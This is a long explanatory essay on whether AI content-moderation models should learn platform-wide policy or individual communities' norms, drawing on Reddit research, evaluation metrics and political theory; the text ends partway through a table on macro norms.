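# Community norms or platform-wide policy: whose standards AI moderators should learn

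## How platforms, communities and moderation models share the work

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments stay up on an online platform. On Instagram or X, the company writes one set of rules and its paid moderators apply it everywhere. Reddit, Discord and Facebook Groups share the work with users, who set up their own communities. Most communities add their own rules, which volunteer members enforce. The company's rules still apply, so comments in a community with its own rules are subject to both sets.

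Part of moderation is now done by moderation models, machine-learning systems that check whether a post or comment breaks a rule. Someone has to choose that rule, and when the company and a community disagree, the choice determines whose speech is removed and who is responsible for mistakes. Most of the research uses data from Reddit, mostly in English, partly because Reddit's moderators often explain their removals publicly.

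### Two layers of rules

Reddit hosts more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". The 2024 text of Reddit's *Content Policy* sets eight rules for all of them. Among other things, these rules forbid harassment and threats of violence, publishing someone's private information, sexual content involving minors, spam and illegal transactions. Reddit employees called admins enforce them. A platform policy is the set of rules that a company or foundation applies to every user and community it hosts, and the platform minimum is the part of that policy that no community may relax. On Reddit the two are nearly the same, because the company's User Agreement allows moderators to make local rules only if these do not conflict with the Content Policy.

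Within that limit, communities make rules that no company would bother to write. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of r/AskReddit, where every post title must end with a question mark. In r/relationshipadvice, posters must state the age and gender of both people in a fixed format. The subreddit for the city of Santa Monica bans calling people paid shills without proof. Moderators write down community rules like these. The term "norm" is broader and covers any standard that moderators enforce in practice, written or not. Researchers call a norm macro if most communities enforce it, meso if a group of them does, and micro if only one or a few do. Even macro norms have exceptions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) points out that some subreddits deliberately permit vulgar or sexualised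 comments.

Reddit's admins also have broader powers than its volunteer moderators. A volunteer can delete content and ban users only within their own subreddit, as *To Act or React?* (Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues, 2019) explains. Admins can silence a user across the whole site, close a subreddit, or "quarantine" it, which keeps it off the front page and out of search results. The User Agreement also reserves Reddit's right to overturn any moderator's decision, while disclaiming responsibility for what moderators do. In practice, Habib and colleagues found, admins rarely banned or quarantined communities except after press coverage or some disaster outside the site. In a report to the state of California covering the first half of 2024, Reddit said that volunteers carried out most community moderation without the company's involvement.

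Platforms and communities both already use automation. Reddit's safety teams run systems that detect violations of the Content Policy, removing content automatically when confidence is high and passing doubtful cases to a person. Volunteer moderators have AutoModerator, a tool that flags or removes posts matching patterns they specify, such as a keyword or a low reputation score for the author. It saves a great deal of labour, but a keyword that often accompanies rule-breaking will also catch innocent posts. Reddit has begun to offer moderators a more flexible, AI-powered tool called Rules Hub. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the company opened it to more subreddits in August 2026.

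### One insult in two places

Members of r/RoastMe post photographs of themselves so that strangers will mock them. *Quid rides?* (Dynel and Poppi, 2019) reproduces a thread in which a young woman mentioned that she ran a podcast, and someone replied with the kind of insult she had come for: "You have a face for podcasts."

The same remark about another debater's face would be an obvious candidate for removal in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum's Rule 2 is "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and the guidance printed in *Venire* (2024), a study of moderation there, gives "You're an idiot" as an example of a violation.

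The setting affects how readers take such comments, as well as how moderators treat them. In *‘I’m going to hell for laughing at this’*, Allison, Bussey and Sweller (2019) showed 117 people comments that supposedly came from r/RoastMe, from its friendly counterpart r/ToastMe, or from two invented communities with no stated tone. Participants consistently rated the comments attributed to r/RoastMe most positively.

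r/RoastMe still has rules. The photograph must show the text "/r/RoastMe" as proof of consent, the person in it must be an adult, and the community forbids hating and bullying. The Content Policy also forbids bullying across the platform, so a roast that turns into bullying breaks both sets of rules. Even participants cannot always tell when that happens. Kasunic and Kaufman (2018), in *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, interviewed sixteen of them and found that those who posted photographs valued the harsh verdicts, but that some worry about psychological harm remained. A moderation model for r/RoastMe therefore has to distinguish welcome insults from unwelcome ones.

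### Where a model gets its standard

A moderation model can draw its standard from written policy or past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares the first to civil law, which works from codified rules, and the second to common law, which works from earlier rulings. Past decisions can shape a model during training, when its parameters are adjusted using thousands of labelled comments. A designer can also show the model a few earlier decisions, called precedents, when it judges a new comment.

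Four designs follow from these choices, and the podcast insult separates them.

A classifier trained on one platform-wide policy, like Reddit's own detection systems, applies the same standard everywhere. It will either allow a mild insult in both r/RoastMe and r/ChangeMyView or remove it from both. That uniformity is the purpose when the classifier enforces a platform minimum. If it replaces the volunteer moderators, however, it will make a mistake in one of the two forums, because r/RoastMe invites insults and r/ChangeMyView prohibits them.

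A pooled model is a single model trained on the moderation decisions of many communities. Its training data includes jibes about people's faces that one community's moderators removed and another's left alone. Unless the input also identifies the community, the model cannot tell these cases apart, and its predictions will drift towards whichever label is more common. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *PluRule* that models trained on aggregated data often miss such local differences. However, a forum with few removals of its own can benefit from a pooled model because it also learns from the decisions of larger forums.

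A per-community model is trained on data from one community alone. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used 100 such classifiers, each predicting what the moderators of one subreddit would remove. A model trained on r/RoastMe would learn to leave up the podcast line that a model trained on r/ChangeMyView would learn to take down. This approach is hard to apply to new or quiet communities, which have few moderation decisions to learn from, and somebody has to maintain a separate model for every community.

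A rule-conditioned model is a general model, usually a large language model in recent work, that receives a community's written rules when it makes each decision. *The Gray Area* (2026) gave models a subreddit's name, description and rules along with the comment, and required them to answer "approve" or "remove". Kachwala and colleagues also supplied the surrounding discussion and asked which rule, if any, the comment broke. When moderators edit a rule, the new text takes effect immediately, without retraining. But the input omits unwritten norms, and where the wording is vague the model relies on what it learned in general training. Adding precedents to the input is one way to reduce these problems.

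### Removal labels

Training a model on past moderation decisions takes many labelled comments, and the cheapest source is the moderation record. A removal label marks a comment as a violation if a moderator removed it and as acceptable if it stayed up. Researchers also use these labels to score models, including models that weren't trained on them.

The label for acceptable comments is the less reliable one. A comment may have stayed up because a moderator approved it, or because no moderator ever saw it. Kachwala and colleagues could define a compliant comment only as one that had drawn no moderator action. Majumdar and colleagues measured this problem on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They took the 1,000 unlabelled posts closest in meaning to posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, judged each one by hand against Bluesky's policy, and found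 34.6% unsafe. Because they had deliberately looked for likely misses, this figure doesn't estimate the rate across the platform; in a random sample of posts, 2.7% were unsafe. But a model trained to treat unlabelled posts as acceptable would learn the wrong answer on about a third of those close cases, which are the ones it most needs to get right.

Removals also contain errors. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, the same annotators judged 83.7% unsafe, so they would not have labelled about one in six. Some of that gap is honest disagreement, since the annotators were researchers and not Bluesky's moderators. The figure also does not transfer to Reddit's volunteers, because Bluesky uses a central service that is part automated and part human. But errors in Reddit's removal records can still reach a model trained on them. For instance, if a record includes AutoModerator's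 actions, every bad keyword match is passed on to the model as a correct decision.

When a moderator deletes a comment without explanation, the record doesn't show why, so a comment removed as spam looks the same as one removed for rudeness. A dataset that needs reasons has to rely on moderators who explain their removals. Kachwala and colleagues started with about 9 million public comments by moderators and could confidently match 672,493 of them to a single rule. After they discarded discussions with deleted material and matches that failed a further check, 13,371 cases remained. The resulting dataset contains few cases from communities that moderate silently and probably few of the worst offences, which moderators often remove without comment. The time gap also distorts the data, because the moderators' comments date from 2005 to 2023, while the rules are those in force in November 2025.

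### Precision, recall and F1

Studies of moderation models report a few standard scores. Suppose a model reviews 100 comments, 20 of which are labeled as breaking a rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Model leaves it | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 3 comments that the model flagged even though they broke no rule are false positives. Precision is the share of flags that were right, here 12 of 15, or 0.80. Recall is the share of violations that the model found, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.69 here.

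Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 89% in this example. It can mislead, because a model that flagged nothing would still reach 80%. In a random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% were unsafe, so flagging nothing would be 97.3% accurate. Kachwala and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each violation with a compliant comment, so a model that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%.

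F1 is also limited because it counts a wrongful removal and a missed violation equally. On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's existing system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22, which means it made no wrongful flags but missed most of the violations the annotators found. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its instructions, reached an F1 of 0.60, but its precision was 0.55, so the annotators considered nearly half of the posts it flagged safe. A platform that most wanted to avoid wrongful removals could reasonably prefer the existing system despite its lower F1.

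Errors in the labels affect all of these numbers. If 2 of the 3 false positives in the table were real violations that no moderator had seen, correcting the labels would raise the model's precision from 0.80 to 0.93 and its F1 from 0.69 to 0.76, without any change in its behaviour.

### The question in three parts

Deciding whose standards an AI moderator should learn means deciding who writes the rules, who interprets them, and whose past decisions count as correct. Different parties can hold these three roles.

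Interpreting the rules is the easiest part of this work to overlook. Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView is a single short sentence, but its moderators apply it using many conventions that are unwritten or only partly written down. They allow insults to public figures and to broad categories of people, because the forum exists partly to argue with offensive views. But they don't allow a general insult that has an obvious target. For example, "People who wear glasses are stupid" breaks the rule if the previous commenter has just mentioned wearing glasses. A general model that received only the text of the rule would have to guess these conventions.

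| Design | Who writes the rule | Who interprets it | Whose past decisions count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-wide classifier | The company | The company's staff | Those of the company's reviewers |
| Pooled model | Each community for itself | The moderators of all the communities, blended | Those of every contributing community, with the busiest weighing most |
| Per-community model | One community | That community's moderators | Those of the same moderators |
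| Rule-conditioned model | One community | A general model, usually built by an outside company | None are needed to run it |

The last cell of the table applies only while the model is running. Researchers test a rule-conditioned model by comparing its outputs with what the community's moderators did, so they again use the removal labels as the measure of a correct answer.

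## Arguments over who should set the standard

Judging a model by how well it matches a community's removal decisions assumes that the community's moderators had the right to make them. Political theorists argued about that kind of right long before social media, in debates about irrigation systems, religious minorities and federal states. Writers on online moderation have borrowed many of their arguments.

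### Rules made by the people who live under them

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that anyone could overuse, such as forests and irrigation water. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), cited large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world as evidence that governments do not always manage these resources better than users do. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government or private owner controlled it. In experiments, letting people talk to one another was enough to reduce overharvesting.

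The principles for long-lasting arrangements in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* include suiting rules to local conditions and letting most of the people affected by the rules take part in changing them.

The argument for community standards is that members know their community's circumstances better than a distant authority does, and that people are more willing to follow rules they helped make. If both claims hold online, human and AI moderators should apply the community's own rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, cite Ostrom for the view that community-made rules work best. They add that newcomers struggle to learn unwritten norms, so a community may do better to write its rules down.

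Monteiro (2026) adds in *Platform Federalism* that platform companies' general principles often give little guidance because the companies try to stay neutral about what their users should value. A community can settle such questions by looking to its purpose. A forum for professionals can insist on decorum, and r/AskHistorians can mark users whose credentials its moderators have checked.

The comparison with irrigation is imperfect because Ostrom's principles begin with clear boundaries around the resource and its users, whereas almost anyone can join a public subreddit under a pseudonym. A more serious difficulty is that rules can be local even when most members have no say in them. If three moderators write the rules for a million members, Ostrom's case for fitting rules to local conditions may still support those rules, but her case for including the people affected does not.

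Some of a community's rules also come from elsewhere. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023 and found that styles of governance spread through networks of moderators and between communities on similar topics. Sharing users did not make communities' rules more alike, but Reddit's 2018 redesign pushed many of them towards similar systems. Copied rules may still suit the community that adopts them, but a written rule isn't by itself evidence of local knowledge.

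### Consent and the cost of leaving

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society of many communities, each with its own way of life. A community could restrict its members in ways that a state could not justly restrict its citizens, because members had chosen to join and could leave. On this view, someone who posts a photograph in r/RoastMe accepts the insults, and someone who finds r/ChangeMyView too polite can argue elsewhere. If joining counts as consent and leaving is a real option, the community's rules bind its members, and a moderation model should apply them.

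Nozick still gave a central authority the job of stopping communities from attacking one another, settling disputes between them and protecting each person's right to leave. Even this very permissive theory therefore includes minimum rules that no community may relax.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman provided terms for testing the consent argument. People who dislike how an organisation is run can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Exit can protect even people who have no vote, because leaders who want to keep their members have a reason to listen.

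Reddit users can leave a subreddit with a click, and anyone can start a rival one, but what they lose by leaving is less obvious. For *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), TeBlunthuis, Kiene and colleagues interviewed 20 people active in clusters of similar subreddits, on subjects such as climbing and vintage audio. The interviewees wanted specific information, the company of similar people and the largest possible audience. A community that serves one of these aims well tends to serve the others less well, because the aims conflict. At the time of the study, r/climbing had 935,621 subscribers and r/climbharder had 117,288. A climber who left the first for the second would lose most of the audience, even if the conversation improved.

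These interviews also partly support the consent argument, since people who already belong to several related communities can leave one and still take part in the others. But the sample was small and left out people who had quit a topic altogether, who would know most about what people lose by leaving.

Leaving is also harder when everyone else stays. Monteiro gives the example of Twitter after its sale, when each user had a reason to stay until enough others had left. A community with the obvious name for its subject has a similar advantage, because newcomers will look there first, whoever runs it.

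Consent also supports the platform's rules, because Reddit's users accepted the company's User Agreement. It favours the community only to the extent that leaving a subreddit is easier than leaving Reddit. That is usually true, but less so where a subreddit is the only large forum on its subject. And people who joined when volunteers made every decision have not obviously consented to a model that the moderators adopted later.

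### Founders, moderators and members

So far, "the community" has meant whoever writes its rules. In *Governable Spaces* (2024), the media scholar Nathan Schneider argues that this is usually a very small group. He uses the term "implicit feudalism" for a pattern in online community software in which founders hold the power and choose their successors, and members who object can do little except leave. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) likewise describes subreddits as governed mainly by their founder and the moderators the founder appoints.

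Schneider traces the pattern to the bulletin boards of the late 1970s and 1980s, which often ran on a computer in somebody's home. The owner paid for the machine and could face legal trouble over what users posted, so it made sense for the owner to have the final say. That reason no longer applies to a subreddit, which runs on Reddit's computers. According to Schneider, the pattern survived because control over a community is a reward for volunteers who receive no wages.

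Members can still complain, and their votes affect which posts others see. Schneider and Seth Frey, who studies online governance, call the freedom to complain "affective voice" and the power to make binding changes, such as voting a moderator out, "effective voice". Ordinary members of subreddits and Facebook Groups mostly lack effective voice, and interviews with people who run such groups indicate that they rarely consult other members about how to use their powers.

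This weakens both arguments for communities. Ostrom's principles require rules that the people affected can change, and a member's consent to join does little to justify whatever the founder's successors decide later. It also affects what a per-community model learns, because the removal labels record the decisions of a few moderators, which may not match what most members want.

Unelected moderators can still know their community well, since they read it every day and deal with its complaints. Schneider accepts that concentrated control may be sensible early in a community's life, and that constant participation would burden people who belong to many communities. Wikipedia's editors, however, elect their administrators, and the developers of Debian, a free operating system, elect a project leader. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that would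 let communities choose their own form of governance, without claiming that any one form is best.

The critique also applies to the company, whose users do not elect its executives. In 2009 Facebook held a user vote on its terms of service, but the result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of users took part. Turnout fell far short, and the company treated the result as advisory.

### One standard for everyone

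Another argument for community standards is that users disagree about what is offensive. A single standard has to side with some of them, most likely the larger or more familiar group. In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) makes a version of this argument about global platforms, saying that a uniform standard would impose one set of values on people from many cultures.

Huang borrows an example from research on rating tasks. An American reading "William is such a Cheesehead" may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise it as a slur from the Second World War. A model trained mostly on Americans' labels would probably leave the comment up everywhere, including in a Dutch forum.

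But a uniform rule need not follow the majority. Monteiro notes that platforms generally have stricter rules on hate speech than American law does, and such rules can protect people whom a majority would leave exposed. Communities also have majorities, so letting each community decide leaves fewer people under someone else's standard only if its members agree with each other more than the platform's users do as a whole.

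Supporters of a uniform standard argue that an authority should treat like cases alike. Two users who post the same sentence on Reddit are subject to the same company, so they say it should treat both posts the same way. In *Lawless* (2019), the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor judges platforms by the values of the rule of law, including clear rules and consistent decisions.

The weak step in the objection from equality is the assumption that the same sentence is the same case in every forum. The podcast insult is invited in r/RoastMe but breaks a rule in r/ChangeMyView, so treating the two comments differently is consistent if the setting counts as part of the case. The objection is stronger when two forums have the same purpose and nearly the same rule, yet one removes a comment that the other allows. It also applies within a community if moderators excuse regulars for remarks that would get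 a newcomer banned.

Equal treatment also depends on whom the mistakes affect. Huang argues that a system with 99.99% accuracy would still be troubling if its errors fell mostly on gay and transgender users or on racial minorities. Per-community models raise the same problem, since members of a quiet forum may get worse decisions than members of a busy one. A platform-wide model avoids that inequality but is likely to make more mistakes in communities with unusual norms.

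### Outsiders and internal minorities

Consent cannot justify what a community does to people who never joined. If members publish a stranger's home address, the stranger has not agreed to the forum's rules and gains nothing from a right to leave. Even Monteiro, who wants communities to have primary authority, accepts that they may harm other communities and people who don't use social media. A community may have little reason to restrain itself for the sake of outsiders, so a higher authority needs the power to intervene. Reddit used such a power in June 2015, when it removed five subreddits, citing their harassment of individuals.

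The company can also see patterns across the site that a single community cannot. A coordinated manipulation campaign, for example, may look like ordinary posting in each subreddit. The law also places some duties on the company, such as the US requirement that platforms report child sexual abuse material.

Those who favour local control can accept all this and still oppose a general speech code, because protecting outsiders requires only a list of specific harms. But people disagree about what belongs on the list. Someone who stumbles on r/RoastMe may find it cruel without being harmed, and a company that treated this reaction as harm could justify almost any rule.

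Other objections concern people inside the community. Philosophers discussed them when debating how far liberal states should let religious and cultural groups govern themselves. In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), Leslie Green pointed out that a minority group often contains smaller minorities. If the group deserves protection from the majority, the people within it deserve protection from the group. Green did not think the right to leave was enough, because people can lose so much by leaving a religion or culture that staying does not prove that they agree.

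Susan Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that when a group claims the right to follow its own customs, its spokesmen are usually older men, who often benefit from those customs. She wanted women, especially young women, to be represented in any negotiation over group rights.

Suppose the moderators of a gaming forum regard sexual remarks about female players as banter and leave them up. A model trained on their decisions will apply the same standard to every new comment, including those the moderators would never have had time to read. Women who left because they found the remarks intolerable will have no influence on the labels.

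The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), took the opposite position, arguing that freedom to leave is the essential protection and that outside authorities should not impose liberal values on a group. His position is stronger for online communities than for the groups he had in mind, because people are not born into a subreddit. Green's argument loses much of its force for one gaming forum among hundreds, but less for a support group with no equivalent elsewhere or the only Wikipedia in a person's first language.

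The company may not protect the minority any better. A platform-wide classifier can mistake a minority's slang for abuse, and the people affected then have no local moderator who understands the mistake.

### Power and responsibility

The legal scholar Kate Klonick called the large platforms "the new governors" in a 2018 article of that name. In *Custodians of the Internet*, published the same year, Tarleton Gillespie treated moderation as central to what platforms do, though companies had often presented it as secondary. Suzor argued that companies with so much discretion over their users should accept limits on it. Their work supports the argument that whoever holds power over people's speech should answer for its use, and that the company should therefore answer for the standard because it holds the final power.

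Events on Reddit in 2023 support the claim about power. Many moderators restricted their subreddits to protest the company's plan to charge outside apps for access to its data, and Reddit took over protesting communities. A company with that much control can't plausibly say that local rules are not its concern, and delegation lets it benefit from volunteers' work while they take the blame for bad decisions.

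Monteiro accepts the diagnosis but objects to the usual remedy of laws that require reports and fair procedures, because they change how a company governs but leave it in charge. Monteiro would divide the power instead. Gillespie also came to want companies to "share the tools to govern collectively". Schneider replies that the present tools would do little for collective government because they were built for rule by a few.

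A company can answer for moderation decisions without making all of them. It could let r/ChangeMyView define rudeness and still be responsible for telling users why a comment was removed, hearing appeals and checking a model for biased errors. Rule-conditioned models complicate this division because moderators who write a clear rule cannot repair another company's general model if it misapplies the rule. They can only reword the rule, add precedents or stop using the model.

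### A platform minimum with local freedom above it

Most of these arguments are compatible with a layered system, in which the company enforces a minimum and communities decide the rest. Political scientists call an arrangement with several levels of authority multi-level governance. The relation between the levels varies by platform. Reddit can close a subreddit, whereas no central company can close a server on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. Other servers can only cut off contact with it. A community's freedom from the company also doesn't make its moderators accountable to members. Subreddit moderators have a good deal of freedom from Reddit but little accountability to members, while Wikipedia editors can take an administrator's powers away.

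Monteiro has worked out one layered system in detail and calls it "platform federalism". Communities would have primary authority over content, ranking and design, and the company would have only the powers listed in an agreement with its users. If a community failed to act against prohibited content, the company could remove the content, issue a warning or place the community under temporary supervision. In worse cases, it could impose suspensions or bans. Communities could challenge the company's actions. Reddit does not fit this model because it can give or withdraw local authority as it likes.

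People who agree on layered rules can still disagree about where the platform-wide minimum should lie. Monteiro argues that limiting it to illegal content, which might look neutral, would give the company both too much and too little to do. Members may be better placed than company staff to judge a defamation claim between two people in their community, while manipulation campaigns may be legal and still require action across the platform. Hate speech is harder because most countries restrict it and the United States largely does not, so a platform must choose the rule itself.

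Somebody also has to interpret the minimum. Reddit's staff and r/RoastMe's moderators both enforce a ban on bullying, but they can disagree about whether a particular joke is bullying. If the company's classifier decides, r/RoastMe loses some freedom whenever the company lowers the score at which comments are removed, even though no rule has changed. The loss could be large and hard for members to notice.

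Several proposals would give this job to a separate body. Monteiro suggests a panel of company and community representatives, or an existing institution such as the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Communities rather than individual users could bring disputes, which would keep the number of cases down. Schneider (2024) imagines an Oversight Board chosen by users that balances local knowledge with global values. Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, proposes several layers of councils that would help write rules as well as judge disputes.

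The boundary can also move. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) describes how Reddit gradually brought its loosely regulated communities under more formal oversight, while moderators' protests and negotiations shaped the company's policies. A company that controls the boundary can keep raising the minimum until little local freedom remains, unless communities have some protection against it.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

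Most researchers judge a language model that moderates by how often its decisions are correct. Huang argues that researchers should also ask whether its decisions are legitimate, meaning that the people subject to them have reason to accept them.

The human moderators whose decisions serve as correct answers sometimes disagree with one another. More training cannot remove every disagreement, because some concern values. Huang compares moderators with judges, noting that 26 of the 43 free-speech cases the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024 drew at least one dissent. Where informed people reasonably disagree, a high accuracy score shows only that a model's decisions match those of whoever supplied the labels.

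Huang therefore separates easy cases from hard ones. An easy case has a clear answer, and users can expect the platform to reach it accurately, quickly and openly. A case may be hard because the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or the wording of a rule works against its purpose. For example, Facebook applied its ban on child nudity to remove a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, then restored it because of its historical importance. In hard cases, Huang argues, legitimacy depends on good reasons and on letting users take part, for instance through comments and appeals.

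Huang therefore gives language models a mostly supporting role. They could pick out hard cases for people to decide, explain decisions, supply background and help users contest a removal. Huang also doubts that they are worth their cost and delay in easy cases. Unlike the argument about legitimacy, that judgement depends on the prices and speeds of the models available when Huang wrote.

A weakness of the proposal is that deciding which cases are easy already requires a standard. Huang suggests treating a case as hard when the model is uncertain or disagrees with a human moderator, but a model can be confident and wrong about a convention it has not encountered. A model unfamiliar with r/RoastMe might class the podcast remark as an obvious insult, and the comment would be removed before anyone asked what the community thought.

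Explanations carry a risk too. Huang acknowledges that a language model's fluent explanations can convince users even when the model doesn't fully understand the context. A persuasive explanation might therefore make a bad decision more acceptable. Surveys of perceived fairness can't distinguish that outcome from better decisions, so accuracy still matters wherever a clear answer exists.

Huang's test also doesn't settle whether the company or the community should set the standard. Users may take part in a decision, but someone must first decide whether that means the members of one subreddit, everyone on the platform, or the outsiders a post affects.

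### Premises that evidence can test

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether those who hold power must answer for how they use it and how much protection a minority is owed. No experiment will settle those questions. Other premises in these arguments are factual claims.

| Factual premise | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Communities enforce substantially different norms | The case for local standards, and the claim that a single standard misjudges some communities |
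| Members of a community agree with one another and with their moderators | The use of moderators' decisions as the community's standard |
| Models trained on local decisions predict them better than pooled models do | The practical case for per-community models |
| A general model can apply a community's written rules as its moderators would | The practical case for rule-conditioned models |
| Members can leave at little cost and find a comparable community | The consent argument, and the reply to Green and Okin |
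| Communities, and not only companies or software suppliers, control the systems in use | The claim that a local rule gives a community real authority |
| Harm spreads beyond the communities that permit it, and platform action reduces it | The case for a platform minimum |
| A model's errors fall unevenly across groups and communities | The equal-treatment argument about mistakes |
| People accept decisions more readily when they helped to make the rules or received an explanation | Ostrom's argument as applied online, and part of Huang's case for legitimacy |

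## How far community norms differ: evidence from written rules and removed comments

If all communities enforced similar norms, it would hardly matter whose standards a moderation model learned. Researchers have measured how much norms differ by collecting communities' published rules and analysing what their moderators remove. Written rules are easy to compare, but they don't show how moderators apply them. Researchers can see what moderators removed, but usually can't tell the reason for each removal.

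### Written rules

In November 2016, Fiesler and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of Reddit's 10,000 most popular subreddits. Only 523 had rules. The researchers sorted these 3,789 rules by hand into 24 overlapping types. Nearly all 523 subreddits had some rule about content or behaviour, but more specific types of rule were far less common.

| Type of rule | Share of the 523 subreddits |
|---|---|
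| Format of posts | 45% |
| Personality, such as "be civil" | 40% |
| Off-topic content | 39% |
| Links to outside content | 37% |
| Harassment | 24% |
| Hate speech | 20% |
| Publishing personal information | 16% |
| Spoilers | 8% |
| Politics | 4% |

A missing rule does not mean that a community permits the behaviour. Reddit's Content Policy already forbids harassment everywhere, so moderators may see no reason to repeat the ban.

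The researchers also trained classifiers on the hand-sorted sample and ran them on 100,000 subreddits in April 2017. The classifiers found rules in 23,752 of them, and a harassment rule in only 2.7% of those. This larger set includes many quiet communities, which partly explains the drop. But the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.96 across rule types, so the hand-sorted percentages are more reliable.

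Only 111 of the 3,789 rules (3%) appeared verbatim in more than one subreddit. That figure understates how similar the rules are, because "be civil" and "don't be a dick" mean much the same thing.

The types of rules varied with a community's subject and showed no clear link to its number of subscribers. Among art subreddits, 85% had a rule about formatting and 56% had one about copyright, while 44% of entertainment subreddits had a rule about spoilers. These percentages are rough, since the sample contained only 35 art subreddits. Sorting rules into types also hides some variety. For example, the researchers classed r/otterable's rule "Your post must contain otters" with other rules against off-topic posts.

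More recent work found more agreement among communities. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) covers 67,545 rules from 5,225 English-language communities, which produced about two-thirds of all activity on Reddit between April 2018 and December 2023. At any given time, about 72% of these communities had a rule on respect for others and 75% had one on spam or low-quality content.

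The rise from 24% for harassment to 72% for respect does not show that communities converged after 2016. "Respect for others" covers hate speech, harassment and general appeals to be nice, which Fiesler and colleagues counted separately. The newer sample also left out communities that the Internet Archive saved less than once every six months, which tend to be less popular. Rules still varied by subject. News communities were 1.58 times as likely as others to have a rule about links, and meme communities were 2.75 times as likely to have one about karma, Reddit's reputation score.

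*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* found that rules on civility and on off-topic or low-effort posts were the most common types in 2,281 subreddits and the ones that moderators changed least often. Moderators changed rules about enforcement the most. According to the study, however, two communities with the same types of rule may enforce quite different norms.

### Rules on AI-generated content

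Thousands of Reddit communities faced the same new problem when generative AI arrived, and Reddit left them to decide how to respond. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected subreddit rules in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the share with a rule on AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2% overall, and from 8.4% to 17.1% in the largest 1% of subreddits.

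The researchers sorted 4,458 rules about AI from the second collection using a language model they had checked against their own judgements. About 55% of the rules contained an outright ban, 24% a ban with exceptions, 18% a requirement that posters disclose their use of AI, and 19% permission for some uses. A rule could fall into more than one group. One salsa community allows members to post AI-written recipes if they make the salsa and include a real photograph of it. About 1% of the rules required AI content, including one that reads "Only post images generated by Ai, that's it".

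Communities also gave different reasons for their AI rules. Almost half of the AI rules in celebrity subreddits cited inauthenticity, compared with 12% of AI rules overall. Many of these subreddits exist to share photographs of a particular person and already banned heavily edited ones. In art subreddits, 26% of AI rules dealt with copyright or piracy, compared with 16% overall. A company writing a single rule on AI images would therefore have to choose between concerns that are more common in some communities than in others.

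Most communities, however, had no written rule about AI. Lloyd and colleagues point out that moderators tend to write rules after an incident exposes a disagreement, so a community without an AI rule may be one whose members already agree. They suggest this is one reason support communities were less likely to have such rules. A rule-conditioned model would get no guidance on AI from those communities' rules, even if their members would strongly object to an AI-written message of sympathy.

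### Macro, meso and micro norms

*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) is the largest attempt to identify norms from moderators' actions, and it introduced the division into macro, meso and micro norms. From May 2016 to March 2017, the researchers saved Reddit comments as users posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete everything below an offending comment. They then kept the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals, each with at least 5,000. This left 2.8 million removed comments.

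Researchers trained a classifier for each of 100 subreddits, using the subreddit's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. Each classifier then went through all 2.8 million comments removed across the 100 subreddits and predicted whether its own subreddit's moderators would remove them. The researchers used these predictions because they could not post each comment in every subreddit and see whether moderators removed it.

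The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 of 0.71 on data split evenly between removed and kept comments. Flagging every comment would score 0.67. A single disagreement between two classifiers is therefore weak evidence that their communities' norms differ, so the researchers relied on patterns across many predictions.

To find macro norms, the researchers selected comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. To find the other norms, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments. This produced six clusters of 3 to 43 subreddits and left four subreddits on their own. For each comment, they divided the share of a cluster's classifiers that flagged it by the share of classifiers outside the cluster that did. They kept the 1% of comments with the highest ratios as the most distinctive of that cluster.

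A program then sorted each selection of comments into ten topics, based on which words tended to occur together. Three annotators read ten comments from each topic, separately wrote down which norm the comments seemed to break, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Level | Comments selected | Norms found | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | At least 96 of 100 classifiers would remove them | 8 | Racist or homophobic slurs, personal attacks, abuse of moderators |
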